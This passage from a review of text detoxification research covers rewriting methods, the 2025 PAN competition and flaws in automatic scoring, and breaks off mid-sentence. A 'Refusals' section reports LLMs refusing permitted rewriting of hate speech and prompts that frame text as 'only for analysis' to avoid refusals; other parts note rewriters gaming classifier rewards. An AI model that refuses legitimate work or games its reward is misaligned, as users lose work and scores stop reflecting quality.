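Hallinan and colleagues' MaRCo, from 2022, takes context into account without needing matched pairs. It uses one language model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text, and replaces words where the two models' predictions differ most. It can therefore pick out a word that is harmless in most sentences but offensive in the one being rewritten. But it still edits individual words, so it helps little when the whole claim is offensive.

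### What newer systems have kept

*Text Detoxification*, from 2025, dismisses methods that use only non-parallel data as impractical, because their outputs often stray far from the original intent. But its own system returns to unmatched posts after a short period of training on pairs. It first fine-tunes an LLM on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out any whose two halves have a similarity below 0.5. It then trains the LLM on offensive posts without showing it the rewrites. For each post *x*, the LLM writes several candidates, and each candidate *o* gets a reward:

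*R* = *λ* × NonToxic(*o*) + Sim(*x*, *o*).

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the candidate is inoffensive, Sim is the candidate's similarity to the original, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Training makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits how far the LLM moves from its fine-tuned starting point.

The classifier does the same job here as in 2018, and the similarity score replaces back-translation as the check on content. The reward also avoids the difficulty with whole words, since the program only has to score finished sentences. But an LLM can still learn to get high scores from the classifier and the similarity model without producing a better rewrite.

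Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, instead create the missing half of each pair, much as Tran and colleagues did for their editing model. They translate a sentence from English into Chinese or German and back, which tends to keep the content but flatten the style, and fine-tune an LLM to recover the original from the result. They translate each new post the same way before the LLM rewrites it, so that the input resembles the training data. They report that for four styles, including Shakespearean English and inoffensive posts, this worked considerably better than prompting an LLM with examples.

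For offensive posts, training without matched pairs saves less human work than it seems to, because the inoffensive training sentences came from ParaDetox, where crowd workers had written them as rewrites. A stronger test would use ordinary polite posts, which any site has in abundance.

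## Training on pairs and prompting language models

Supervised fine-tuning uses matched pairs to train a model, giving it an acceptable rewrite for each offensive post. The standard example is BART, an encoder-decoder that Logacheva and colleagues trained on ParaDetox in 2022. Developers now fine-tune a fairly small model, prompt a large one, or combine the two.

### Fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, BART reads an offensive sentence *x* and has to predict the human rewrite *y* word by word. At each step it sees *x* and the correct rewrite so far. The loss for a pair is

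−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

In one ParaDetox pair, "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" becomes "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty". After "Some", BART might at first give "idiots" a probability of 0.7 and "people" 0.1. The loss for "people" is then 2.3, and training adjusts the network until "people" becomes more likely. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.2. The other words are copied from the original, so training mostly adjusts the prediction of the word that has to change. However, training also penalizes "Some folks", although it is a good rewrite.

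A stronger model scores higher after training on the same pairs. BART has a J score of 0.68 on the ParaDetox test set. *DetoxLLM* reports 0.78 for LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), after fine-tuning on ParaDetox. Most of the gain was in fluency, which rose from 0.89 to 0.98.

Both models did worse on unfamiliar posts, mostly from other platforms such as Facebook and Fox News. BART fell to 0.50 and LLaMA 2 to 0.60. BART also struggled with disguised swear words such as "sh\*t". It rewrote 15 texts containing them, and only two of the rewrites were inoffensive and kept the meaning.

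Developers can reduce the cost of fine-tuning a large model by freezing the original network and training a small addition to it, a method called LoRA. Each table of numbers *W* in the network becomes *W* + *cAB*, where *A* and *B* are two thin tables and *c* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together might have 128,000. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with fine-tuning the whole network on a multilingual model called Aya-101. LoRA did as well, with a joint score of 0.42 against 0.41.

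Training also requires relatively few pairs. ParaDetox found that most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 pairs. When Alimova and colleagues tested how well training on English or Russian pairs carried over to Tatar, the scores stopped improving after about 7,000 English or 5,000 Russian pairs.

### Prompting

The simplest prompt is a bare instruction to rewrite the post. A developer can also add a few example pairs (few-shot prompting) or tell the model to work in steps, for instance by finding the offensive words first (chain-of-thought prompting). None of these methods requires training the model, and few-shot prompting needs only a handful of pairs. But the developer has to run or rent a large model for every post, and examples and reasoning make each request longer.

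Prompted models tend to change the text too much. In a 2024 test on Russian, reported in *MultiParaDetox*, a prompted LLaMA scored 0.90 for inoffensiveness, higher than the human rewrites, but only 0.29 for similarity to the original. Its joint score was 0.20, against 0.49 for a version of mBART (multilingual BART) fine-tuned on Russian pairs. Newer models make fewer unnecessary changes, although GPT-5 Chat still changed too much in Tatar.

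Freer rewriting can also help. In an earlier paper on the nine-language data, Dementieva and colleagues found that an mBART model fine-tuned on all nine languages at once struggled with English phrases that needed heavy rephrasing, while an LLM given step-by-step instructions produced more reasonable results.

### Refusals

A prompted model may also refuse to rewrite a post because the abuse in it triggers the model's safety training. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine LLMs on requests to rewrite hate speech, in English and five multilingual settings. Every model refused some requests, at rates from 3% to 32%. These rates probably overstate how often models would refuse to rewrite ordinary swearing.

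A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request" contains nothing offensive, so a service that checked only for toxicity would accept it as a successful rewrite and publish it under the user's name. In the *DetoxLLM* tests, LLaMA 2's chat version scored 98% for inoffensiveness but 0.20 for similarity, largely because it answered so many posts with refusals.

The *DetoxLLM* paper concludes that developers should fine-tune chat models further before using them for rewriting. That was reasonable advice for 2023 models, but many later ones comply with most requests. Developers still write prompts with refusals in mind. Alimova and colleagues, for example, told the models in their 2026 tests that the text was only for analysis and should not be blocked.

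### Combining the two

The most common combination uses an LLM once, to write training pairs, and then trains a smaller model on them to rewrite the actual posts. *DetoxLLM* and the ParaDeHate experiment by Yuan and colleagues both work this way. This approach keeps the cost per post low, but the smaller model also learns the LLM's mistakes.

Running two models in sequence has been less successful. Alimova and colleagues had a fine-tuned model clean up Tatar posts, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro edit its output. The pair scored 0.640 on one test set, against 0.636 for Gemini alone, but 0.642 against 0.653 on another, so the extra step added computation without reliably improving the scores.

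### The 2025 competition

The most extensive comparison of these approaches is the 2025 PAN competition, which Dementieva and colleagues describe in their overview. It covered 15 languages, with 600 offensive test posts in each. Teams got 400 training pairs for each of nine languages, plus the larger English and Russian collections, but none for Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Japanese or Tatar. The organisers received 26 submissions for the final test and ranked them by an automatic joint score.

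The organisers also ran several baselines. Two were trivial, with one copying the post and the other deleting any word on a list. A third translated the post into English, rewrote it with a BART trained on ParaDetox, and translated it back. The strongest was mT0, a multilingual encoder-decoder that a team had fine-tuned for the 2024 competition. The organisers also gave a basic instruction to LLMs, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

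| System | Nine languages with pairs | Six without |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| GemDetox: fine-tuned Gemma 3 with examples in the prompt | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| MetaDetox: prompted DeepSeek, best of several drafts | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| sky.Duan: mT0 combined with Qwen3 | 0.676 | 0.501 |
| Pratham: mT0 with word lists | 0.676 | 0.575 |
| mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| jellyproll: mT0, with word replacement in three languages | 0.675 | 0.605 |
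| adugeen | 0.670 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| o3-mini, basic prompt | 0.562 | 0.484 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Translation through English | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| Copying the post | 0.475 | 0.482 |

A system that copied every post unchanged would have scored almost 0.48, so the scores are easy to misread. On the nine languages, the winner closed a little over half the gap between the score for copying and the score for the human rewrites, and GPT-4 closed a little over two fifths.

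The top-ranked systems also have similar scores. Four teams beat the mT0 baseline on the nine languages, none by more than 0.010, not counting jellyproll, whose difference from the baseline is small enough to be due to rounding. The combination of mT0 and Qwen3 scored exactly the same as mT0 alone in eight of the nine languages and slightly higher in Chinese.

The older method still performed well on English posts. The translation baseline did not have to translate these, so its English score of 0.684 is effectively BART's own. GPT-4 scored 0.708 and the best team 0.742.

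The organisers conclude that prompting alone "appears insufficient" without fine-tuning or more advanced prompts. MetaDetox used more advanced prompts without fine-tuning and came within 0.0002 of the winner's score on the nine languages. It gave DeepSeek examples and step-by-step instructions, then chose among its drafts. When an LLM judge regraded the entries, MetaDetox moved ahead of the winner on those languages.

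### Why GPT-4 overtook mT0

On the six languages without training pairs, mT0's score dropped by 0.103 and GPT-4's by only 0.058, which put GPT-4 narrowly ahead. The test posts in these languages were probably not much harder, since the human rewrites and the copies scored about the same in both groups of languages. According to the organisers, mT0 dropped further because it had not been trained to rewrite text in these languages, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on text in a broader range of languages.

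This fits Hebrew and Japanese, where GPT-4 led by 0.098 and 0.055, but it fits the other languages less well. The overview says GPT-4 "clearly" outperformed mT0, with Italian as the only exception, but mT0 also scored higher in Tatar (0.580 against 0.468) and Hinglish (0.351 against 0.333). Italian is close to Spanish, which was in mT0's training data. Many Tatar swear words come from Russian, which was also in that data, so mT0 may have recognised them.

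Neither model was much use in Hinglish, where copying the post unchanged scored 0.419. A site therefore has to test methods in each language rather than rely only on the average, and include an unchanged copy in the comparison.

### How the winning system worked

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes the winner, which used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The team started with the 3,600 human pairs, translated all of them into each of the six new languages, and added pairs that its own model had generated. About 17,800 pairs remained after cleaning.

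For each post, the system prompted the model in the post's language to find the offensive parts, work out the meaning, rewrite the post in neutral words and check the result. The prompt also included the three most similar offensive posts in the training data, with their rewrites, and any words in the post that were on a list of offensive words.

The team trained a LoRA adapter with about 65 million parameters, 0.55% of the model's size. It trained the adapter first on all 15 languages, then on only the six new ones, and finally on the rewrites the model had produced. Training took about three hours on a single GPU, and the model fits on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

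*GemDetox* reports gains of 0.081 from the examples and 0.088 from the step-by-step instructions, but these are running totals that include a switch from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to the 12-billion one. On the nine languages, the separate gains were 0.022 from the examples, 0.059 from the larger model, 0.007 from the instructions and 0.042 from the last two rounds of training. On the six new languages, the examples lowered the score by 0.015. A developer copying this system should probably pay for the larger model before refining the prompt's wording.

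The final score is also inflated. According to the paper, the system wrote three versions of each post, used the human reference rewrite to calculate a joint score for each, and kept the version with the highest score. A live site has no reference rewrite. This advantage could easily account for the whole 0.010 lead over mT0 on the nine languages, but it is less likely to explain all of the 0.071 lead on the other six.

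The team checked 150 outputs in each language for errors. About 30% of the Amharic outputs were ungrammatical or meaningless, and the system scored 0.446 in Amharic, lower than the 0.461 for copying the post unchanged. In Hinglish, 6.7% of outputs still contained offensive words. The model also overlooked regional Spanish slang, replaced a French slur with "idiots", and sometimes removed legitimate political criticism from Hebrew posts.

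### Adding offensive-word lists to prompts

El Attar and colleagues tested the word-list idea separately. Their program looks up each word of a post in a list for that post's language and adds any matches to the prompt. For "lol i'm just f\*ckin with ya!", the plain prompt contains only an instruction to detoxify the sentence. The other prompt includes the swear word, with instructions to remove it and keep the meaning and style similar.

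Across the 15 competition languages, the longer prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's joint score from 0.33 to 0.41 and the older GPT-3.5's from 0.15 to 0.32. Aya-101 fine-tuned with LoRA improved less, from 0.42 to 0.45, presumably because it had already learned which words to remove. These scores are not comparable with the competition's because El Attar and colleagues measured fluency differently.

GPT-4.1 mini improved because its rewrites stayed closer to the original posts. Their similarity to the originals rose from 0.74 to 0.85, while their inoffensiveness fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The list seems to have stopped the model from rewriting harmless parts of the post. But only the longer prompt asked for the meaning and style to stay the same, so that instruction may have contributed to the improvement. A fairer test would have included it in both prompts.

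The lists are easier to make than pairs, and a few common swear words account for most of the matches. *AEGIS* (2026) takes a related approach, marking the offensive parts of a post and refining the rewrite over several rounds. It presents its results as a trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving meaning, which is also the best way to interpret El Attar's results.

### Explaining the offence first

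The *DetoxLLM* system, from 2024, explains what makes a post offensive before rewriting it. For a post that swears at an airport security agency and calls its staff thieves, it would first point out the swear word and the personal attack. It then writes a new version based on both the post and the explanation. Finally, a separate small model compares the new version with the original and warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed.

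Whether the explanation helps depends on the size of the model. The *DetoxLLM* paper trained several models on the same pairs, with and without explanations. For LLaMA 2, adding explanations to an otherwise similar prompt raised the share of inoffensive outputs from 92% to 96% and similarity from 0.56 to 0.58. For the much smaller BART, similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.38. Small models may be unable to learn to explain and rewrite posts at the same time.

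Even the LLaMA 2 version's outputs were very different from the original texts. The same model trained on ParaDetox had a similarity of 0.85 and a higher joint score (0.60 against 0.55), but only 73% of its outputs were inoffensive.

Four raters judged outputs for 200 posts and preferred *DetoxLLM* to the ParaDetox BART. Among the posts that could be rewritten, they gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of *DetoxLLM*'s outputs and 40.6% of BART's. However, a BART trained on the new pairs without explanations got 65.6%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training data. The explanations may be more useful to the person who wrote the post, because they show why it was considered offensive. Raters gave 70% of the explanations the top grade for how convincing they were, but the people who wrote the posts didn't take part.

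### Separate critics

AMEND, the system built by Wang, needs no training. It prompts one model to write three drafts in different roles. For the bus post, they might look like this:

- **Minimal editor:** "This new bus timetable is bad. The last bus leaves before my shift ends."
- **Tone rewriter:** "This new bus timetable needs to change. The last bus leaves before my shift ends."
- **Paraphraser:** "Under the new timetable, I finish work after the last bus has gone."

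Three critics then score each draft without information about which role produced it. One scores only toxicity, one scores how well the draft keeps the original meaning, and one scores fluency. The system picks the best draft that scores at least 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency. If that draft still contains offensive words, the minimal editor tries once to repair it. The system accepts the repair only if it meets the same minimums and is less offensive.

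On 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among the three drafts scored 0.589, against 0.539 for the best single role. The minimal editor supplied 57% of the chosen drafts and the paraphraser 7%. Allowing up to three rounds of revision raised the score by 0.006, which could be chance, and in one case the toxicity score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.78 in the second. The final version therefore stops after one repair. It scored 0.660 on 100 new sentences, against 0.611 for the version with up to three rounds.

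The critics and the writer are the same small model with different instructions, so the critics can miss whatever the writer missed. About 12% of the final outputs still contained a listed offensive word. The model was a compressed Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might do considerably better. Wang's joint score relies on a word list and can't be compared with the competition's.

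On Wang's Apple computer, the method took an average of 38 seconds and more than nine calls to the model per post. That might be fast enough for a queue of posts awaiting moderation, but not for a live chat.

### Languages with little data

For Tatar, Alimova and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on Russian and Tatar texts, used it to translate their Russian pairs, and kept only the translated pairs that preserved the original meaning. This gave them 31,218 training pairs. They trained three LoRA adapters for mT0 on different parts of the data, and the system uses these to generate 180 candidate rewrites for each post.

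They compared this system, Tatoxa, with some of the newest models in any published test of rewriting. The first test set in the table comes from the 2025 competition, and the second is their own collection of 701 posts.

| System | Competition posts | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
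| mT0, English prompt | 0.580 | 0.537 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa and a prompted Gemini have both since passed the best Tatar score in the 2025 competition, which was 0.617. Tatoxa's lead is doubtful because its scoring is circular, and on the new posts it was only 0.020 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

Alimova and colleagues tested one language with one prompt, which is too little to support their general conclusion that commercial LLMs still do not handle the task effectively. The leading developers have also released stronger models since. The 2025 competition is an even weaker guide to what prompted models can do now, because the GPT-4 model it used was already two years old.

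Training directly on another language worked less well than translating its pairs. With 400 French pairs, mT0 scored 0.557 on the new Tatar posts, almost the same as its score with 400 Tatar pairs (0.560). With 400 Russian pairs it scored 0.490, even though Russian and Tatar are culturally close. Alimova and colleagues suggest that mT0's earlier training on Russian may have made it harder to retrain.

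*Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (Agbeyangi, 2026) describes a much simpler system for two African languages, with 178 pairs in each. It runs on an ordinary laptop. A small classifier labels a sentence as toxic or non-toxic, mostly from its words and two-word phrases. If the sentence is in the collection of pairs, the program returns the stored human rewrite. Otherwise, it replaces any offensive words listed in its dictionary.

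Agbeyangi reports that the system rewrote every toxic sentence it detected. That result depends heavily on the stored rewrites, and the paper gives no separate figure for new sentences, which would make up nearly all of what a live site receives. Detection was also unreliable in isiXhosa, where the classifier was right 63% of the time on average, compared with 83% in Yoruba.

Some of the stored rewrites are poor examples. One turns the isiXhosa for "I will hurt you" into "I feel hurt by your words or actions", which hides a threat. Another changes the Yoruba for "There is no hope for you" to "There is hope for you if you work hard". The collection has only 178 pairs, so a native speaker could recheck all of it in a day or two, and that would probably improve the system more than a better classifier would.

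## Measuring whether a rewrite is good

Researchers grade rewrites on non-offensiveness, content preservation and fluency. Software does most of the grading because human raters are slow and expensive. But its scores have sometimes matched human ratings poorly, and some scoring rules give a fairly good score to a program that returns every post unchanged.

### The three measures

The measures have changed several times, so scores from different tests are rarely comparable:

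| | ParaDetox, 2022 | PAN competition, 2024 | PAN competition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensiveness | Share of rewrites that a classifier labels inoffensive | Classifier's probability that the rewrite is inoffensive | The same, compared with the original and a human rewrite |
| Content preservation | Cosine similarity to the original | Cosine similarity to the original | Weighted similarity to the original and a human rewrite |
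| Fluency | Share of rewrites that a grammar classifier accepts | Overlap of letter sequences with a human rewrite (ChrF) | XCOMET-lite, a model for grading translations |

The 2025 rules, set out in Dementieva and colleagues' overview, use three texts for each post: the original *s*, the system's rewrite *g* and a human reference rewrite *r*.

A higher TOX score means a less offensive rewrite. A classifier trained on about 5,000 labelled texts per language estimates how likely each text (the original, the rewrite and the reference) is to be offensive. The rewrite scores 0 if it is more offensive than the original and 1 if it is less offensive than the reference.

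SIM measures content preservation. With the weights given in *GemDetox*, it is

SIM = 0.4 × cos(*s*, *g*) + 0.6 × cos(*g*, *r*).

FL measures fluency. XCOMET-lite compares the rewrite with both the original and the reference, so FL partly measures meaning as well.

Over *n* posts, the joint score is

J = (1/*n*) Σ TOX · SIM · FL.

The earlier bus post reads "This new bus timetable is crap, you idiots. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." In this example, the reference is "This new bus timetable is bad. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." The table shows invented but plausible scores for three possible outputs. For simplicity, TOX here is the classifier's probability that the text is inoffensive.

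| Output | TOX | cos(*s*, *g*) | cos(*g*, *r*) | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Deletion: "This new bus timetable is, you. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Rewording: "The new bus timetable doesn't work. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

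For the rewording, SIM is 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.90, and the product is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.79. A system that produced outputs like these for three posts would have a J of (0.08 + 0.43 + 0.79) / 3 = 0.43.

The three outputs get nearly the same SIM score, with the copy scoring highest. The same happened with real English posts in the 2025 competition, where copies averaged 0.892, deletion 0.882 and the fine-tuned mT0 baseline 0.872.

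### How a copy can score 0.475

In the ParaDetox tests, copying every post unchanged scored 0.02 on J, because the classifier labelled only 2% of the copies inoffensive. In the 2025 competition, copying averaged 0.475 on J across the nine languages with training pairs, while the best system scored 0.685. The copies in those languages averaged about 0.90 on SIM, 0.86 on FL and 0.61 on TOX.

In English, an unchanged copy of the original post gets a SIM score of 0.89. It receives the full 0.4 for similarity to the original, plus 0.6 times the original's similarity to the reference, which was about 0.82. The copy's FL score is unsurprising because most offensive posts are reasonably fluent.

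The TOX score is harder to explain. A copy is exactly as offensive as the original, so it escapes the penalty for making a post worse. But it is normally more offensive than the reference, so it does not earn full marks either, and Dementieva and colleagues do not state what a text between those two limits gets. *GemDetox* prints a formula that would explain the result. With one reference, it amounts to

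TOX = (*p* + *b*) / 2,

where *p* is the classifier's probability that the rewrite is inoffensive, and *b* is 1 if *p* is no higher than the reference's probability and 0 otherwise. The copy of the bus post would get (0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 instead of 0.10, and its product would rise from 0.08 to 0.43.

This formula can't be quite right, because it would penalize rewrites that are cleaner than the reference, and the official rules reward those. But the results suggest that an unchanged post does get about half marks. No system in the published results, including the copying baseline, averaged below 0.51 on TOX in any language.

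The joint score, J, is hard to interpret because copying a post unchanged earns about half marks. On the six languages without training pairs, copying scored 0.482, although it leaves all of the offence in place, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.484. The model removed most of the offence, averaging 0.94 on TOX against 0.62 for copying, but it strayed further from the originals, averaging 0.63 on SIM against 0.90.

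The joint score J can also rise while content preservation falls. Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025, *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*) added two training objectives to a Russian rewriter, including one for recognising offensive words. Non-offensiveness rose from 0.59 to 0.93 and similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.72, so J, calculated here without fluency, rose from 0.45 to 0.66. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much lost meaning a site will tolerate, so a test report should always give the separate scores.

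The 2025 rules also favour the human references, which averaged 0.854 on the nine languages. The scoring program compares each reference with itself, so the reference gets full marks on TOX and at least 0.6 on SIM regardless of its quality. Dementieva and colleagues report that no team outperformed the references in the automatic ranking, but an equally good rewrite in different words would have scored lower.

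### What human raters made of the same outputs

Logacheva and colleagues checked their automatic scores against people's judgements on 200 sentences from the ParaDetox test set. Three raters from a pool of six researchers in natural language processing graded each output pass or fail for non-offensiveness, content and fluency. An output passed overall only if it passed on all three criteria.

| System | Automatic J | Passed overall | Automatic similarity | Passed on content |
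|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.46 | 21% | 0.93 | 44.5% |
| CondBERT | 0.62 | 15% | 0.77 | 25% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.62 | 37% | 0.71 | 41.5% |
| BART, 1,393 mined pairs | 0.55 | 50% | 0.81 | 70.5% |
| BART, ParaDetox pairs | 0.68 | 76% | 0.86 | 92.5% |

J gives partial credit and the raters did not, so a J of 0.62 can't be compared directly with a pass rate of 15%. The two measures should still rank the systems in a similar order, but they did not. CondBERT and ParaGeDi tied on J, although raters passed more than twice as many of ParaGeDi's outputs. Both scored higher on J than the BART model trained on mined pairs, but raters passed more of the BART model's outputs than of either system's.

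Most of the disagreement was about content. CondBERT's single-word replacements keep similarity high even when they reverse the meaning. For example, "Your types of examples are very interesting" shares nearly every word with the insult it replaced. Deletion has a similar problem, since "your types of examples are" no longer expresses an opinion.

Logacheva and colleagues found that automatic and human scores agreed well only on fluency, with a correlation of 0.89. The automatic and human joint scores were almost uncorrelated. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference rewrite, was no substitute for human scores. It gave unchanged copies of the original posts 53.9 out of 100, compared with 42.5 for CondBERT and 25.4 for ParaGeDi, because the human-written references changed so few words.

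### One classifier in two roles

The 2018 experiments are circular for a different reason. Dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi used Davidson's classifier both to sort their training texts and to grade the finished rewriter, so the classifier's mistakes affect the training data as well as the scores.

When the same classifier sorts the training data and scores the rewrites, its mistakes can make the rewriter worse without lowering its score. Suppose the classifier wrongly treats "ain't" as offensive. It sorts harmless sentences with "ain't" into the offensive pile, the rewriter learns to replace the word, and the classifier counts each replacement as a success. If the classifier also misses sarcasm, sarcastic insults end up in the inoffensive pile, the rewriter learns to treat them as acceptable, and the classifier counts sarcastic outputs as successes too. An accuracy of 99% therefore shows that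 the rewriter learned to produce text this classifier labels inoffensive, though some of that text may still be offensive.

Logacheva and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting Jigsaw's data in half. They trained one classifier on the first half to select offensive sentences for ParaDetox, and another on the second half to grade rewrites. This protects against errors that only one classifier makes, but not against biases in the crowd's labels, which both halves share.

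A milder form of circularity is common in competitions, where teams often train on the organisers' data. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each rewrite with a classifier and tries again if the probability of toxicity is above 0.5. The team trained this classifier on the same public dataset that was used to train the official scoring classifier.

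The overlap seems not to have helped here. Their system averaged 0.88 on TOX across the nine languages, the same as the mT0 model they started from, and its J was lower (0.612 against 0.675). The overlap still makes the TOX score weaker evidence than an independent check. Using the scoring model itself to choose among candidate rewrites, as the Tatar system Tatoxa did, is a more direct way to inflate a result.

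### Testing the measures in nine languages

The 2024 competition ranked systems both automatically and by human evaluation. *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Farid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team that won the human ranking mostly prompted a Llama 3 model and had an average joint score of 0.774. It was not in the automatic top three. The automatic winner, a fine-tuned mT0, came second in the human ranking, with 0.741.

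*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) tests the measures against the human ratings from that competition. Native speakers had graded about 16,600 rewrites of 900 posts in nine languages. The paper calculates each measure's Spearman correlation with these grades, which is 1 if both rank the rewrites in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The 2024 fluency measure, ChrF, did worst, with almost no correlation with human fluency grades in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. ChrF counts letter sequences that the rewrite shares with the reference, so a fluent sentence that uses different words scores low. This may be why the prompted Llama 3 did so much better with human graders, since prompted models tend to reword more. XCOMET-lite correlated positively with human grades in all nine languages, but the correlation was weak in German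 and Hindi and at best moderate elsewhere. *GemDetox* describes XCOMET-lite's agreement with people as "near-perfect", which these results do not support.

The new formula, with its 0.4 and 0.6 weights, did not clearly improve the measurement of content preservation. Similarity to the original alone agreed best with human ratings in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. Protasov and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that raters may favour rewrites that stay close to the source. A simpler explanation is that raters were asked whether the rewrite meant the same as the original, which did not involve the reference.

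The new TOX rules matched human grades more closely than the classifier's plain probability did in every language except English. The new joint score also matched them more closely than the old one in all nine languages. A simpler version, which multiplied only TOX and XCOMET-lite, did better still in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The 2025 rules are therefore better than the old ones, even though they score copies so highly. This is possible partly because people graded the output of 20 systems, nearly all of which changed the posts, so a measure could correlate well with those grades and still give a copy the wrong score.

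### Language models as judges

After the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues regraded the entries with an LLM judge. They first compared several LLMs' scores with human ratings. On fluency, no untuned model had a correlation above 0.35 in any language. Part of the reason may be that people had called 92% of the training outputs fluent, which left little variation for a judge to predict. The prompt's example sentences were also crude. The one labelled "partially" fluent ended in random letters, whereas rewriters usually make subtler mistakes.

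Dementieva and colleagues used XCOMET-lite to score fluency. To score offensiveness and content, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 12,279 human-rated pairs. In most languages, its scores agreed with people's ratings better than those of the untuned models. Protasov and colleagues also tuned a Llama model to judge fluency. It beat every alternative in English but did notably worse in most other languages.

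The judge graded 100 posts per language instead of the 600 in the automatic test. In English, the best systems scored 0.893 and the human references 0.846. Systems also beat the references in Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, although by only 0.011 in Ukrainian.

Here are the English scores in more detail:

| English posts | J, automatic | SIM, automatic | J, LLM judge | SIM, LLM judge | TOX, LLM judge | FL, both |
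|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, basic prompt | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.893 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 |
| MetaDetox | 0.742 | 0.861 | 0.893 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| Human references | 0.822 | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.885 |
| Copy | 0.353 | 0.892 | 0.370 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.739 |

The two systems did not beat the references on offensiveness. They scored 0.035 higher on content, or three to four posts in 100, and 0.02 to 0.03 higher on fluency, which the LLM judge did not assess.

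The two content measures also give different results for o3-mini. Its rewrites scored lower on cosine similarity to the originals than those of almost any other system, but the judge rated nearly all of them as keeping the meaning. Either measure could be misleading. Cosine similarity falls when a model rewords heavily, even if the meaning stays the same. The judge was trained on yes-or-no answers, so it may miss a lost detail or a weakened complaint when the general meaning is the same.

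The judge learned its TOX score from human raters who said which of two texts was *more toxic*, so a high score means that the rewrite is less offensive than the original, though it may still be offensive. Changing "you idiots" to "you fools" could count as a success. A copy ties with the original and gets 0.5, which is why copying still averaged 0.432 on the nine languages.

The judge's scores for Hebrew are hard to believe. It gave the human references only 0.58 for content and the *GemDetox* system 0.908, although a second person had checked every human rewrite. The judge was trained on ratings in nine languages, not including Hebrew, so nobody had tested it against Hebrew speakers' judgements. The same is true of the other five languages added in 2025.

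A system described as "better than human" may therefore only have scored higher than one set of reference rewrites on one scoring method. Those references are not the best that people can do. For example, one crowd worker's rewrite in ParaDetox is the ungrammatical "now i feel like worthless". In 2022, BART also scored higher than the human rewrites on the automatic J, by 0.68 to 0.66. Logacheva and colleagues did not include the human rewrites in their manual evaluation, so we don't know which rewrites people would have preferred.

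### A test protocol

To judge whether a rewriter is good enough, a site needs people to grade its rewrites of the site's own posts. Around 200 posts per language, with three raters for each post, is a reasonable start. If 76% of 200 rewrites pass, the true rate is probably between 70% and 82%. Detecting rare errors takes a larger sample, because a serious error that never appears in 200 rewrites could still affect up to about 1.5% of all rewrites, or 300 in every 20,000.

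The main sample should be a random selection of the posts the site would send to the rewriter, including those its classifier has flagged by mistake. A random sample will contain few threats, sarcastic posts, reclaimed slurs or posts in a minority dialect, so the tester should collect extra examples of each and report the results for each group separately. None of the posts should come from the training data.

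Raters should be fluent in the language and dialect of the posts, and they should not know which system wrote which output. They need to answer at least four questions:

1. Seeing only the rewrite, does it break the site's rules on offensive language?
2. Seeing both texts and the post being replied to, does the rewrite make the same point and take the same side?
3. Does it add anything that the author did not say?
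4. Does it read at least as well as the original?

The first question avoids the problem with asking "which is more toxic?", which is that a rewrite can be milder than the original and still break the rules. The third is separate because raters can judge that a rewrite keeps the original meaning and still notice an invented detail. The tester should report the share of outputs that pass all four, the share that pass each one, and how much the raters agreed. In the ParaDetox evaluation, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.64 and 0.68, so even experts judging short sentences disagreed fairly often.

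Every system should face the same posts as these baselines:

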